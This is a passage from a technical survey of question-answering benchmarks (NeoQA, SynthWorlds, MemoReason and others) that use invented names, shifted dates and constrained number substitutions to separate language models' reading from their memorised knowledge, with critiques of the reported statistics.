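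This is plausible, but ordinary common sense may explain a good deal of the result. One of the three printed examples asks which problem, mentioned by a clinic administrator, an app for sharing anonymous data could reduce. The options, slightly shortened, are:

- difficulty in recruiting privacy experts for feedback sessions
- shortages caused by delays in finding norovirus hotspots
- mixed public opinion about the app's privacy safeguards
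- concerns that the app's encryption is too weak

The correct answer is the shortages, the only option that a clinic administrator would be likely to raise and that such an app would help with. Two of the other options are complaints about the app itself. A careful person could therefore answer correctly without reading the story.

The way GPT-4o wrote the wrong options may have encouraged this. It was told to make them believable by using details from elsewhere in the story. Those details help mislead a model that has the articles. For a model without the articles, they may fit the question worse than the true answer does.

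In another example, the question is what percentage voter turnout rose by, and the options are 15%, 28%, 35% and 45%. Common sense doesn't favour 35%, the correct answer, so GPT-4 Turbo chose it either because of GPT-4o's habits or by luck. Lucky guesses would account for about three in ten of its correct answers.

Testing models from other companies could separate the two explanations, but Glockner and colleagues didn't do this. If those models guessed as well as GPT-4 Turbo, similarity to GPT-4o would not be the main cause. Google's Gemma 3 did guess about as well on OKBench, whose questions an OpenAI model wrote, but those questions were about real news, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

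Guessing has a limited effect on NeoQA's overall score. A model that always guesses gets some answerable questions right but every unanswerable one wrong, so it scores zero overall. Guessing affects accuracy on answerable multi-hop questions more, because some of them can be answered correctly without the articles.

### How to make invented answers harder to guess

The simplest precaution is to test every question on a model without the documents before publishing it. NeoQA did this only for time-span questions, and it told GPT-4o to reply "Unknown" unless it was certain, so a question could pass even if the model could have guessed the likely answer. A stricter check would make several models from different companies guess and remove the questions they all get right. Three models guessing independently at random among four options would all be right on only about one question in 64, so the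 check would discard few questions by accident.

Another approach would be to have a program pick details such as the turnout figure or the name of the sculpture at random, much as PhantomWiki picks hobbies and jobs, and tell the model to write the story around them. The model's habits would then give no clue to the answer.

A question's wrong options, or distractors, also affect how well it tests a model. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) describe a common shortcut in which a model picks any answer of the right type, such as a place when the question asks where something happened. Their dataset includes distractors designed to mislead models that use such shortcuts. NeoQA's pipeline already produces material for good distractors, because it discards two of the three versions of each new event. If a council postpones a vote in the chosen version and approves the plan in a discarded one,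 both answers come from the same model and suit the question equally well. A model that hasn't read the articles would have little reason to prefer the true one.

A benchmark maker could also drop the options and ask for free-form answers, which are much harder to guess. Scoring would then be a problem, as it was for RepLiQA, where correct answers lost marks for their wording. Glockner and colleagues chose multiple choice partly to avoid paying for a model to judge the answers.

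Filtering can also make the stories less like the documents that people want models to read. Much of what happens in real news is what a sensible reader would expect, so if a benchmark maker removes every answer that models can guess, the remaining stories will be more surprising than real news.

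## Real facts with new names and dates moved 39 years (SynthWorlds)

Some of NeoQA's answers are easy to guess because a language model made up the stories. Real facts are harder to guess and are already consistent with one another, but a model may have memorised them. SynthWorlds, which Gu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, takes real facts, renames every named entity and shifts every date. It also keeps a version of each document and question with the real names and dates, so researchers can compare a model's scores on the two versions.

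### How a real fact becomes a fictional one

The facts come from a January 2025 copy of Wikidata, the database that AntiLeakBench also uses. Gu and colleagues process them in five steps:

1. **Choose connected facts.** A program starts from the subjects of Wikipedia's most popular pages and follows their links to other entities for 11 rounds. It keeps only a dense core, in which every entity has at least 19 links to others in the core.
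2. **Rename the entities.** GPT-4o-mini invents a new name for each person, place, organisation or other named thing.
3. **Move the dates.** The program adds the same offset to every date.
4. **Write the fictional document.** GPT-5 mini receives the altered facts about one entity and writes an encyclopedia-style page from them.
5. **Map it back.** GPT-5 mini marks the invented names with the entities' Wikidata numbers, then replaces the invented names and dates with the real ones.

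SynthWorlds contains 6,290 pairs of pages with about 161,000 facts, and 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions that need two to four facts from different pages. The whole set cost $372 in model fees.

The first step also needs a correction for balance, because a few relations, such as "located in", make up much of Wikidata. The program picks a relation with probability proportional to its number of candidate facts raised to the power 0.4. If one relation has 100 candidates and another has one, the chance of picking the more common relation falls from 99% to about 86%.

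Writing the fictional page first keeps the model from adding facts from its training data. A model asked to write about Austria might mention Vienna even if the supplied facts don't, but it has no such facts to add about an invented country.

The two pages in a pair should differ only in their names and dates. A program checks that they contain the same Wikidata numbers and rejects pairs whose wording differs too much. Two researchers then compared 798 facts with the pages and found no contradictions, though about 1% of the facts were missing. A third researcher found no faults in 30 pairs of questions.

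Some errors got through. One of the printed real-world questions asks when a historian began living in "Arathon", which is almost certainly an invented name that the program failed to change back.

### Names that still make sense

Random new names would produce nonsense, such as a person born in a school. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, avoided this by giving historical countries invented names that suit a country. SynthWorlds has 956 types of entity, and many of their names depend on each other, so Gu and colleagues use two rules.

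**Type-consistent naming** means that each new name suits the kind of thing it names, so a river gets a river's name. **Name-derivation consistency** means that if one original name contains another, the new name for the first contains the new name for the second.

| Real name | Invented name |
|---|---|
| Vancouver, a city | Metronis |
| George Vancouver, the man it is named after | Altheon Metronis |
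| Ryan Reynolds, born in Vancouver | Derek Veylan |

To apply the second rule, the program looks for pairs of entities that have a recorded relation in Wikidata and where one name contains the other. It renames the entity with the shorter name first. The city of Vancouver therefore becomes Metronis before George Vancouver gets a new name, although the real city was named after him. GPT-4o-mini then receives the man's connection to Metronis and builds his new name from it.

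Changing related names together keeps questions about names answerable. "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes the same question about Derek Veylan, and the answer changes from George Vancouver to Altheon Metronis. If the city and the man were given unrelated names, Metronis would be named after someone called, say, Tobren Hale on the fictional page.

New names can also reveal too much about the original entities. Gu and colleagues give the example of renaming Tokyo "Torioka", which still sounds Japanese. Type descriptions can do the same. Wikidata classes Vancouver as a "city in British Columbia", so the program replaces the place names in the description until it reads "city in province of country".

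The program finds named things by their capital letters, so it misses lowercase words like "einsteinium". A page saying that einsteinium was named after a scientist with an invented name would reveal that he is Albert Einstein, so Gu and colleagues removed pages where this could happen.

### Adding 39 years by hand

Gu and colleagues write the offset as δ = 39 without a unit, but their sample pages show that it is in years. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born on 15 January 1974. In both versions, the writer's career begins 20 years after his birth year.

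The table applies the same offset to four dates.

| Original date | Date plus 39 years | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15 January 1935 | Tuesday 15 January 1974 | The weekday stays the same |
| Tuesday 20 January 2009 | Monday 20 January 2048 | The weekday moves back by one |
| Friday 29 February 2008 | None | 2047 is not a leap year |
| Saturday 5 December 1987 | Saturday 5 December 2026 | Later dates land in the future |

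The weekday depends on the number of leap days in between. Most spans of 39 years contain ten of them, which makes 39 × 365 + 10 = 14,245 days, or exactly 2,035 weeks. About a quarter of the spans contain only nine, so the weekday moves back by one. Barack Obama took office on a Tuesday, and his counterpart takes office on a Monday. (Spans that cross 1900 or 2100 have one leap day fewer, because those are not leap years.)

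Because 2047 is not a leap year, a program that moves 29 February 2008 forward 39 years has to use 28 February or 1 March instead, or leave the date out. Intervals measured in days can also change slightly. From 28 February to 1 March is two days in 2008 but one in 2047. Intervals in whole years stay the same, and so does the order of events, except that an event on 29 February can end up on the same day as one from the day before or after.

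As of 5 December 2026, the 39-year shift puts only original dates after 5 December 1987 in the future. An award that Silverberg won in 1988 moves to 2027, and one from 2004 moves to 2043, but the fictional page still describes both in the past tense. Fewer of the shifted dates are in the future each year, so the test changes slightly over time.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this mismatch, in software that disguises personal details in a prompt before it leaves the user's computer. The software can limit the offset so that past dates stay in the past and future dates in the future, or it can move the prompt's current date by the same amount. For SynthWorlds, the second method would mean telling the model that today is 5 December 2065. The question-answering prompts that Gu and colleagues print don't give a current date.

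Subtracting 39 years would also keep past events in the past, but it would put websites from the 2000s in the 1960s and so conflict with the general knowledge the benchmark is supposed to leave intact.

### Which offset to choose

The best offset depends on what it must hide and preserve. Elmahallawy and colleagues want to hide private dates from the company running the model, so they exclude shifts that keep weekdays or seasons. Shifting dates by a whole number of years keeps the season. This helps in a benchmark because a harvest festival stays in autumn, but it also leaves the original day and month as a clue.

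*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016) describes patient records with dates moved to between 2100 and 2200. Each patient has a separate random offset that preserves the time of day, the approximate season and the weekday, which hospital researchers often need.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Caution should be taken when using electronic health record database*, objected to a study that used such a database to compare weekend and weekday admissions. They pointed out that shifting dates preserves the day of the week only if the shift is a whole number of weeks. That is correct, but they were wrong to say that the database's description does not address the problem, since it states that the shift kept the day of the week.

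An offset of 28 years would preserve both weekdays and leap days for most modern dates, because it contains seven leap days and is exactly 1,461 weeks long. Between 1901 and 2099, a whole-year offset can preserve 29 February only if it is a multiple of four. Every such offset also moves US presidential elections to other election years and Summer Olympics to other Olympic years. The 39-year offset moves the 2008 election to 2047, which is not an election year, so a model is less likely to associate the date with a real election. Elections remain four years apart whatever the offset.

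*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such cycles affect models' answers. The study took 3,000 questions based on old New York Times articles and changed the year in each by one, five or ten years. It tested six models without giving them any documents and counted how often the reply still matched the original answer. GPT-4's score fell from 43.1% to 13.3% when the year moved by one or ten, but only to 17.0% when it moved by five. The other models showed the same pattern.

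Wallat and colleagues suggest that repeating events, such as elections every four years, explain the smaller drop at five years, but this explanation does not fit well. A four-year cycle should matter most at four and eight years, and a five-year cycle should matter at ten years as well as at five. The scores for one and ten years are also identical in five of the six models and differ by only 0.1 points in the sixth, which suggests an error. Avoiding election cycles is a sensible precaution, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes a difference.

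Round years are another possible concern. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes models trained on data in which every year was shifted by a constant. The researchers chose most of their offsets so that 2023 would not land on a multiple of five, although one offset, −18, moves it to 2005. This matters when an experiment is about a single year, but SynthWorlds contains thousands of dates, and some will land on round years whatever the offset.

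The same experiment shifted nearly all four-digit numbers, whether or not they were dates, so a 1500-metre race could become a 1518-metre race. SynthWorlds can avoid this mistake because Wikidata labels its dates.

### Why heights and populations are missing

Gu and colleagues left out quantities such as heights and populations. An invented mountain that kept Everest's height of 8,848 metres would still be recognisable. Changing the values could have produced facts that make no sense, such as a mountain 80 kilometres tall or a city with more people than its country, so a program would need constraints on which numbers can go together.

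Dates are easier to change than populations because adding the same number of years to every date keeps them in order. Adding a constant to every population would make a village of 200 people as large as a town, and multiplying every population by the same number would preserve the ratios between them.

Because of the omission, the benchmark has no questions about which of two cities is larger or how much a country has grown, although such questions are common in practice.

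### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the two versions the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = score on real names − score on invented names

A gap of zero means that the real names gave the model no net advantage. They measured it on the multi-hop questions in four settings:

- **Closed-book:** The model sees only the question.
- **One-step retrieval:** A system fetches documents once, and the model answers from them. The system is HippoRAG 2, which did best in the MuSiQue experiment with Llama-3.3-70B.
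- **Interleaved retrieval:** The model writes one step of reasoning, the system uses it to search again, and so on for up to ten rounds.
- **All needed documents:** The model gets ten documents, including the two to four that contain the answer.

The table shows F1 on real names, then on invented names, with the gap in brackets.

| Setting | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
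|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) |
| One-step retrieval | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) |
| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) |
| All needed documents | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

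In the closed-book setting, models scored about 20 on real names and almost nothing on invented ones, which is what a benchmark builder would hope for. Unlike NeoQA's questions, those in SynthWorlds have no answer options and give a model little to reason from.

With one-step retrieval, scores rose in both versions, but the gap between them widened by 1 to 5 points. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that retrieval reinforces models' reliance on memory, but the evidence is weak. For Gemini and gpt-oss-120b, the gap widened by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The closed-book gap also can't be larger than the closed-book score on real names, so it could not have been very wide.

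Part of the gap comes from the search. In tests with GPT-5 mini, the top five results included 56% of the needed documents when the names were real and 45% when they were invented. The retrieval system itself uses language models, which may handle unfamiliar names less well. A missing document also matters more in the invented world. If a search for Ryan Reynolds's birthplace fails, a model may still remember that it is Vancouver, but it can't recall the invented answer, Metronis.

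Interleaved retrieval narrowed the gap for all four models, but only two of them improved overall. GPT-5 mini gained 4.5 points on real names and 13.7 on invented ones, and Gemini's gains were larger. The smaller gpt-oss model got worse on both versions, and its gap narrowed only because its score on real names fell further. A narrower gap is therefore an improvement only when the score on invented names has risen. Gu and colleagues report that the gpt-oss models had trouble with the required format.

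### Why the gap disappears when the documents are there

When models had all the needed documents, they did slightly better on invented names than on real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory can distract a model from the text. One printed question that supports this asks which conflict the German emperor William I took part in, and the gold answer is the Napoleonic Wars. He also took part in the Franco-Prussian War, so a model that relies on memory could be marked wrong for a true answer, as with Napoleon's two occupations of Vienna.

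The scoring may also favour invented names. A model that answers "Kaiser Wilhelm I" when the gold answer is "William I, German Emperor" gets little credit under F1. An invented person usually has only one name, so a correct answer is less likely to lose points this way.

This result helps explain why GPT-5 did so much worse on the HotpotQA questions that Liu and colleagues rewrote, even with the correct documents. GPT-5 mini scored 90.1 on SynthWorlds, so invented names alone probably don't make documents that much harder to read. The drop is more likely to have come from damaged texts or the removal of easier questions than from GPT-5 being unable to answer from memory. This explanation is tentative because the comparison is between different models and different questions.

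### Finding a page by following links

The second task tests whether memory helps an agent navigate between pages by clicking links. The agent starts on one page, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, and has to reach another, such as Ryan Reynolds's. It can go back to earlier pages and has at most 30 steps. The shortest route usually takes about five clicks and never more than 11.

Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of pages and rated each pair's difficulty by the average number of clicks it would take to get from one page to the other by choosing links at random. These averages ranged from 50 to 10 million. The agent saw only the links on each page in one setting and could also read the text in the other. The table gives the percentage of targets that the agents reached, in the same format as before.

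| Model | Links only | Links and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 50.8 / 19.8 (31.0) | 52.3 / 30.6 (21.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 / 15.6 (20.5) | 41.5 / 28.0 (13.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 13.2 (15.4) | 31.5 / 22.4 (9.1) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 / 16.2 (23.7) | 45.6 / 30.3 (15.3) |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 / 17.4 (27.9) | 49.4 / 31.6 (17.8) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 / 16.2 (27.4) | 45.4 / 28.5 (16.9) |

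The text helped much more when the names were invented. It raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by 10.8 points with invented names and by 1.5 points with real ones. But even with the text, all six models did better with real names. Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, did no better than the ordinary Kimi K2.

A gap remains in this task because the text describes only the current page, and the agent also needs to know where its links lead. An agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area can click on Ghent because it already knows that Ghent is in Belgium. In the invented world, it has to open the renamed city's page to learn which country the city is in.

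The agents' written reasoning shows them doing this. When given only the links and real names, GPT-5 mini mentioned in 48% of its steps something it had not yet seen on any page, and Gemini did so in 60%. When they were also given the text, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. Memory therefore has a large effect on a search agent's results, even when every page it needs is available.

### When a gap measures a bad default

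A large gap doesn't always mean the renamed task is hard. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tests how well newer models repair errors in tables, using both real and renamed entries. In 190 rows about films, the year field contains three consecutive years instead of one. The middle year is correct in 167 of those rows (88%).

DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the correct year for 91% of the real films, but for 18% and 13% of the films in two renamed versions. The year ranges were the same in all three versions. The other commercial models gave 171 to 176 correct answers on the real films and 24 to 48 on the renamed ones.

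With the real titles, the models could recall when a film came out. Without them, DeepSeek mostly chose the first year in the range. The prompt did not specify which year to choose, so this was a reasonable guess. But always choosing the middle year would have scored 88% without any knowledge of films, so one extra line in the prompt might close most of the gap.

The knowledge advantage gap has the same weakness. It measures how much better a model does with real names than with invented ones, where it can't rely on memory. A better prompt or search method can improve the model's performance on invented names, as interleaved retrieval did, while its memory stays the same.

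### Can a model recognise the renamed world?

Renaming keeps the pattern of facts, so a model might still recognise a city from the dates it changed hands and its links to other cities. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues showed each fictional page to GPT-5 mini, told it that the names were invented and asked which real thing the page described. They removed every page that it identified. This check cost $188, half the total.

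The check with GPT-5 mini was stricter than the real test in one way, because models taking the test aren't told that the pages describe real things. It was more lenient in two other ways, because GPT-5 mini was asked to look for patterns in the dates but not told that they had been shifted, and because it saw only one page at a time. A model taking the test may see ten pages, which together contain more clues.

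On the sample page for Mumbai, renamed Crescendo, the city joins "Lumeria" on 28 June 1897 and leaves on 14 August 1986. Subtracting 39 years gives 1858 and 14 August 1947, the day before India became independent. A reader who suspects that the city was once under colonial rule could work out the offset from this page and apply it to every other page.

A separate offset for each document, as in the hospital records, would limit the damage. But it would scramble the order of events on different pages, so a question that combines dates from two pages would have the wrong answer.

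Other research shows that removing names is often not enough.

- *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text without real names, to keep them from learning facts. The researchers note that some descriptions still identify a person, such as "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country".
- Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that uses the internet to identify people behind pseudonyms from what they have written. It did so with high precision, so GPT-5 mini's failure to recognise a page in one attempt is weak evidence that nobody could.
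- *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) examines whether someone can identify people in a network without names by comparing it with a second network that has them. The researchers stress that this is difficult even with a large second network.

Matching SynthWorlds to Wikidata should be easier than matching two social networks, because its facts are a direct copy with new labels. A program could compare the links, the types of relation and the intervals between dates. *Entity Alignment For Knowledge Graphs* (2022), a survey of methods for finding the same entity in two databases, reports that methods based mainly on names do much worse when the names differ, and that a method that also uses other attributes lost less accuracy.

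A model taking the test normally has no copy of Wikidata to search, though, so it must rely on memory. The tested models showed little sign of recognising anything. When reasoning in the invented world, the agents never mentioned an entity from outside the pages they had seen, which they probably would have done if they had identified Crescendo as Mumbai. The near-zero closed-book scores are weaker evidence, because a question with one or two invented names contains almost nothing to recognise.

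Recognizing a renamed entity would also give a model only limited help. A model that identified Derek Veylan as Ryan Reynolds would know that he was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver, but it would still have to find George Vancouver's new name, Altheon Metronis, in the documents. Recognition would help more with questions about dates, because a model that had worked out the offset could add 39 to a remembered year and answer without finding the right page.

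## The same question with real and invented details (MemoReason)

SynthWorlds leaves out heights and populations because new values could contradict the rest of the text. A benchmark can change such numbers if someone first writes down how they depend on each other. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) does this for 100 texts about well-known subjects. Each item in the benchmark pairs one real version of a question with ten invented ones.

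### Swapping the answer in a real text

Earlier researchers changed only the answer in the supporting text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, a number or a date, and replaced that answer wherever it appeared in the text. In one altered text, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

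They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap, and defined

memorisation ratio = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

where *o* is the share of replies that give the original answer and *s* is the share that give the substitute. They trained several sizes of Google's T5 model on Natural Questions. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was much lower on questions whose answers had not come up in training. Adding altered texts to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%, so the habit was not hard to change.

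The swaps also made some texts ungrammatical. When the substitute came from another question in the same dataset, people judged it grammatical 84% of the time, compared with 98% for the original answers. One altered text contains the phrase "the His Airness River". *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls swapping the most popular way to test conflicts between a text and a model's memory, and notes that it can damage the grammar and so lower scores.

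### Templates for school mathematics

Word problems are easier to alter cleanly because a formula gives the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times, following conditions such as that a division must give a whole number. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

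Most of that evidence did not hold up when retested. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others, and only eight showed a significant change. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. The test is now too easy for the strongest models, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest with frontier models from 2026, treats it as saturated.

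### CofCA's unmatched questions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered whole passages in *CofCA*. They used a language model to replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, and changed the wording by translating the passages into Chinese and back. Language models then wrote 900 multi-hop questions about the new passages, and people checked the questions. For comparison, the team took 900 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4 scored 82.3 F1 on the HotpotQA questions but 62.8 on CofCA's two-step questions.

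Tighidet and colleagues object that the two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. They are right about the main comparison, but CofCA also includes a closer one, for which Wu and colleagues altered another 300 passages from HotpotQA and used only two-step questions. GPT-4's F1 fell from 78.6 on the originals to 70.5 after the replacements and 67.3 after the rewording. This 11.3-point drop is a little over half the 19.5-point gap in the main comparison, so unmatched questions probably explain a good part of the main gap but not all of it. The questions in the closer comparison are not exactly matched either, because the team apparently wrote new ones for the altered passages.

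### How MemoReason makes a pair

Most of MemoReason's 100 texts are introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme. Some are news reports about attacks. The team processed each text in four steps:

1. **Mark the details.** Annotators label every name, number and date that can change. There are 14 types of entity, and each has attributes that must change together, such as a country and the adjective for its people.
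2. **Write the rules.** Annotators list the relations that must survive the replacement, such as numbers that add up to a total.
3. **Invent names.** Claude Opus 4.6 suggests names that suit the text, and the team checks Wikipedia and the web to make sure that they don't exist.
4. **Choose numbers and dates.** A mixed-integer linear programming solver, a standard tool for finding values that satisfy a list of equations and inequalities, picks new values that obey the rules.

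The program also keeps numbers and dates in their original order and draws new values from a limited range around the old ones, which keeps details such as lifespans realistic. Annotators reworded some descriptions that would reveal the real subject. For example, they could broaden "the greatest sprinter", which identifies one real person even if his name is changed.

One of the prompts contains a short practice passage about a children's science club. It is shortened here, with one possible set of valid replacements.

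| Original | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| In 2022, Nora, aged 6, joined the club. | In 2019, Velune, aged 5, joined the club. |
| In 2023, a year later, her older brother Sam joined too. | In 2020, a year later, her older brother Torvic joined too. |
| Sam was 8, so he was 2 years older than Nora. | Torvic was 9, so he was 4 years older than Velune. |
| The club won 3 robotics rounds and 2 quiz rounds, 5 in total. | The club won 7 robotics rounds and 4 quiz rounds, 11 in total. |

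Three rules keep the new version consistent:

- second year − first year = 1
- brother's age − sister's age = stated age gap
- robotics rounds + quiz rounds = total

Without the first rule, the solver could pick 2019 and 2024, which would make "a year later" false. Without the third, the text could give 9 as the total of 7 and 4, and a question about the total would have two defensible answers.

Rules preserve only what the annotators noticed. If Sam was 8 when he joined in 2023, Nora was probably 7 by then, so the stated two-year gap is doubtful. The second rule repeats this likely error in every new version.

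Each text has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three answer types. The question types are looking up a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inference. The answer types are easiest to see with questions about the science club:

- **The answer changes.** How many more robotics rounds than quiz rounds did the club win? (1 in the original, 3 in the replacement)
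- **The answer stays the same.** How many years after his sister did the brother join? (1 in both)
- **The text has no answer.** How much did membership cost? (The model should reply that it cannot determine this.)

This gives 1,200 real items and 12,000 invented ones.

### Two hours of work per text

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, rules, questions and answers. Fifteen colleagues with knowledge of language models then checked the drafts and met to settle disagreements. They had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs. Tighidet and colleagues estimate that annotation took about 200 hours, or two hours per text. A later audit found another 15 flawed questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the team corrected them.

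This is far more human work than SynthWorlds needed, but the program can fill in the same templates again whenever the published versions end up in training data.

### What nine models scored

The models received one text and one question at a time and had to give only a short answer. A program first checked for an exact match with the gold answer, and a language model then judged the remaining replies. The language model's verdicts agreed with a person's on all 200 replies in a sample, so MemoReason mostly avoids the wording problem that lowered scores on RepLiQA.

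The table gives the change in accuracy from real to invented details, in percentage points, for the questions whose answers change. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Arithmetic | Time | Other inference | Looking up a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −1.4 [−9.2, +6.5] | −15.6 [−23.2, −7.8] | −7.4 [−14.6, 0.0] | −9.3 [−13.6, −4.8] |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −4.0 [−12.9, +4.6] | −3.7 [−11.5, +4.1] | −15.7 [−24.8, −6.5] | −6.0 [−12.0, +0.1] |
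| gpt-oss-20b | −4.8 [−9.3, −0.5] | −4.8 [−9.3, −0.6] | −11.3 [−18.2, −4.5] | −7.0 [−12.0, −2.6] |
| gpt-oss-120b | −4.7 [−9.4, −0.2] | −7.4 [−11.3, −4.0] | −11.8 [−18.8, −4.9] | −7.8 [−12.5, −3.7] |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.9 [−13.2, −0.7] | −4.6 [−10.3, +1.0] | −8.1 [−15.1, −1.4] | −4.2 [−7.7, −1.4] |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.3 [−10.2, −0.8] | −4.4 [−9.2, 0.0] | −10.0 [−17.7, −2.5] | −5.0 [−9.0, −1.7] |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5 [−11.8, −1.5] | −2.6 [−8.3, +2.9] | −10.4 [−16.1, −5.0] | −5.4 [−10.3, −0.9] |
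| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 [−9.5, +3.6] | −4.1 [−9.7, +1.4] | −12.6 [−19.1, −6.4] | −1.9 [−6.2, +2.4] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2 [−12.4, −2.1] | −6.7 [−10.8, −3.1] | −9.6 [−15.1, −4.6] | −3.1 [−7.3, +0.8] |

Every value is negative, but the intervals are wide because each cell is based on only 100 questions. The paper's headline drop of 15.7 points is the largest of the 36, and the true drop could plausibly be as small as 6.5 points. The results combined over the three kinds of reasoning question are more reliable. There, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and all nine intervals exclude zero.

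Results differed for the other two answer types. On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same, the change ranged from −6.0 to +1.5 points, and only three models did significantly worse. On questions without an answer in the text, some models did slightly better with invented details and some did worse.

### Claude's error ratio

Averaged over all the questions, the drops are smaller.

| Model | Accuracy, real details | Accuracy, invented details | Drop in points | Error ratio |
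|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 |

The error ratio divides the error rate on invented details by the error rate on real ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the experiment, it is

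(100 − 92.30) / (100 − 95.67) = 7.70 / 4.33 = 1.78.

Claude got 52 of the 1,200 real items wrong (4.33%) and 924 of the 12,000 invented ones (7.70%). Its accuracy was 3.37 points lower on the invented items, and its error rate was 78% higher.

The ratio exaggerates differences between strong and weak models, though. OLMo 3 7B Think lost more points than Claude, but its ratio is only 1.28 because it made so many errors to begin with. A few faulty items would also raise the ratio most for the models that make the fewest mistakes.

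### Replacing only some of the details

Tighidet and colleagues also made versions that replaced 10% to 90% of the details, following the same rules. Six of the seven models in this test were least accurate when 50% to 80% of the details were replaced, and slightly more accurate when all of them were. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.67% with real details to 91.88% at 80% replacement, then rose to 92.30% at full replacement.

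This is probably because a half-altered text contradicts what the model learned in training. Such a text might keep Neil Armstrong's name but move the Moon landing to 1974. If all the details are new, nothing in the text cues the model to answer 1969.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a fact links two details, such as a name and a year, and the program replaces each independently with probability *p*. The chance that it replaces exactly one is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% at *p* = 0.1, 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 32% at *p* = 0.8. Conflicts between real and invented details are therefore most common when half the details are replaced. Familiar details help less and less beyond that point, so the lowest score could occur at a replacement rate a little above 50%.

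The conflict also lowers the score, which is a reason not to use partly altered texts to measure how much familiar details help. Longpre and colleagues altered texts in this way, replacing only the answer. Partial replacement is still useful in tests that create such conflicts on purpose.

The evidence for the dip is weak. The six recoveries were only 0.42 to 0.87 points, and Tighidet and colleagues note that they have not shown these recoveries to be statistically significant. UnSeenTimeQA's audit of older benchmarks found the opposite on TimeQA, where GPT-4 did better when only the answer was new than when the main person was new as well.

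### Did the models repeat the real answers?

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the drop occurs because models skip the reasoning and recall the real answer. For each model, they checked how many of its wrong answers on invented items matched the answer to the real version. This "shortcut rate" was between 1.0% and 3.2% for reasoning questions, and they conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors.

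Each percentage is an average across all the questions. For each question, it uses the share of wrong replies that match the real answer, or zero if the model never got the question wrong. Claude's rate of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions therefore means that the shares add up to about six. Each question has ten versions, so this could represent anywhere from 6 to 60 replies. Claude gave 325 wrong replies, so between about 2% and 19% of them repeated the real answer. The paper's conclusion holds even at the top of this range, but by a smaller margin.

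A low rate is also expected when every detail is new, because a text about an invented space programme may not prompt a model's memory of the real text about Apollo. A fairer test keeps the real names, which can still prompt that memory, and changes only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rates of the four models tested this way were also low, at 2.0% to 3.2%.

### What else could lower the scores

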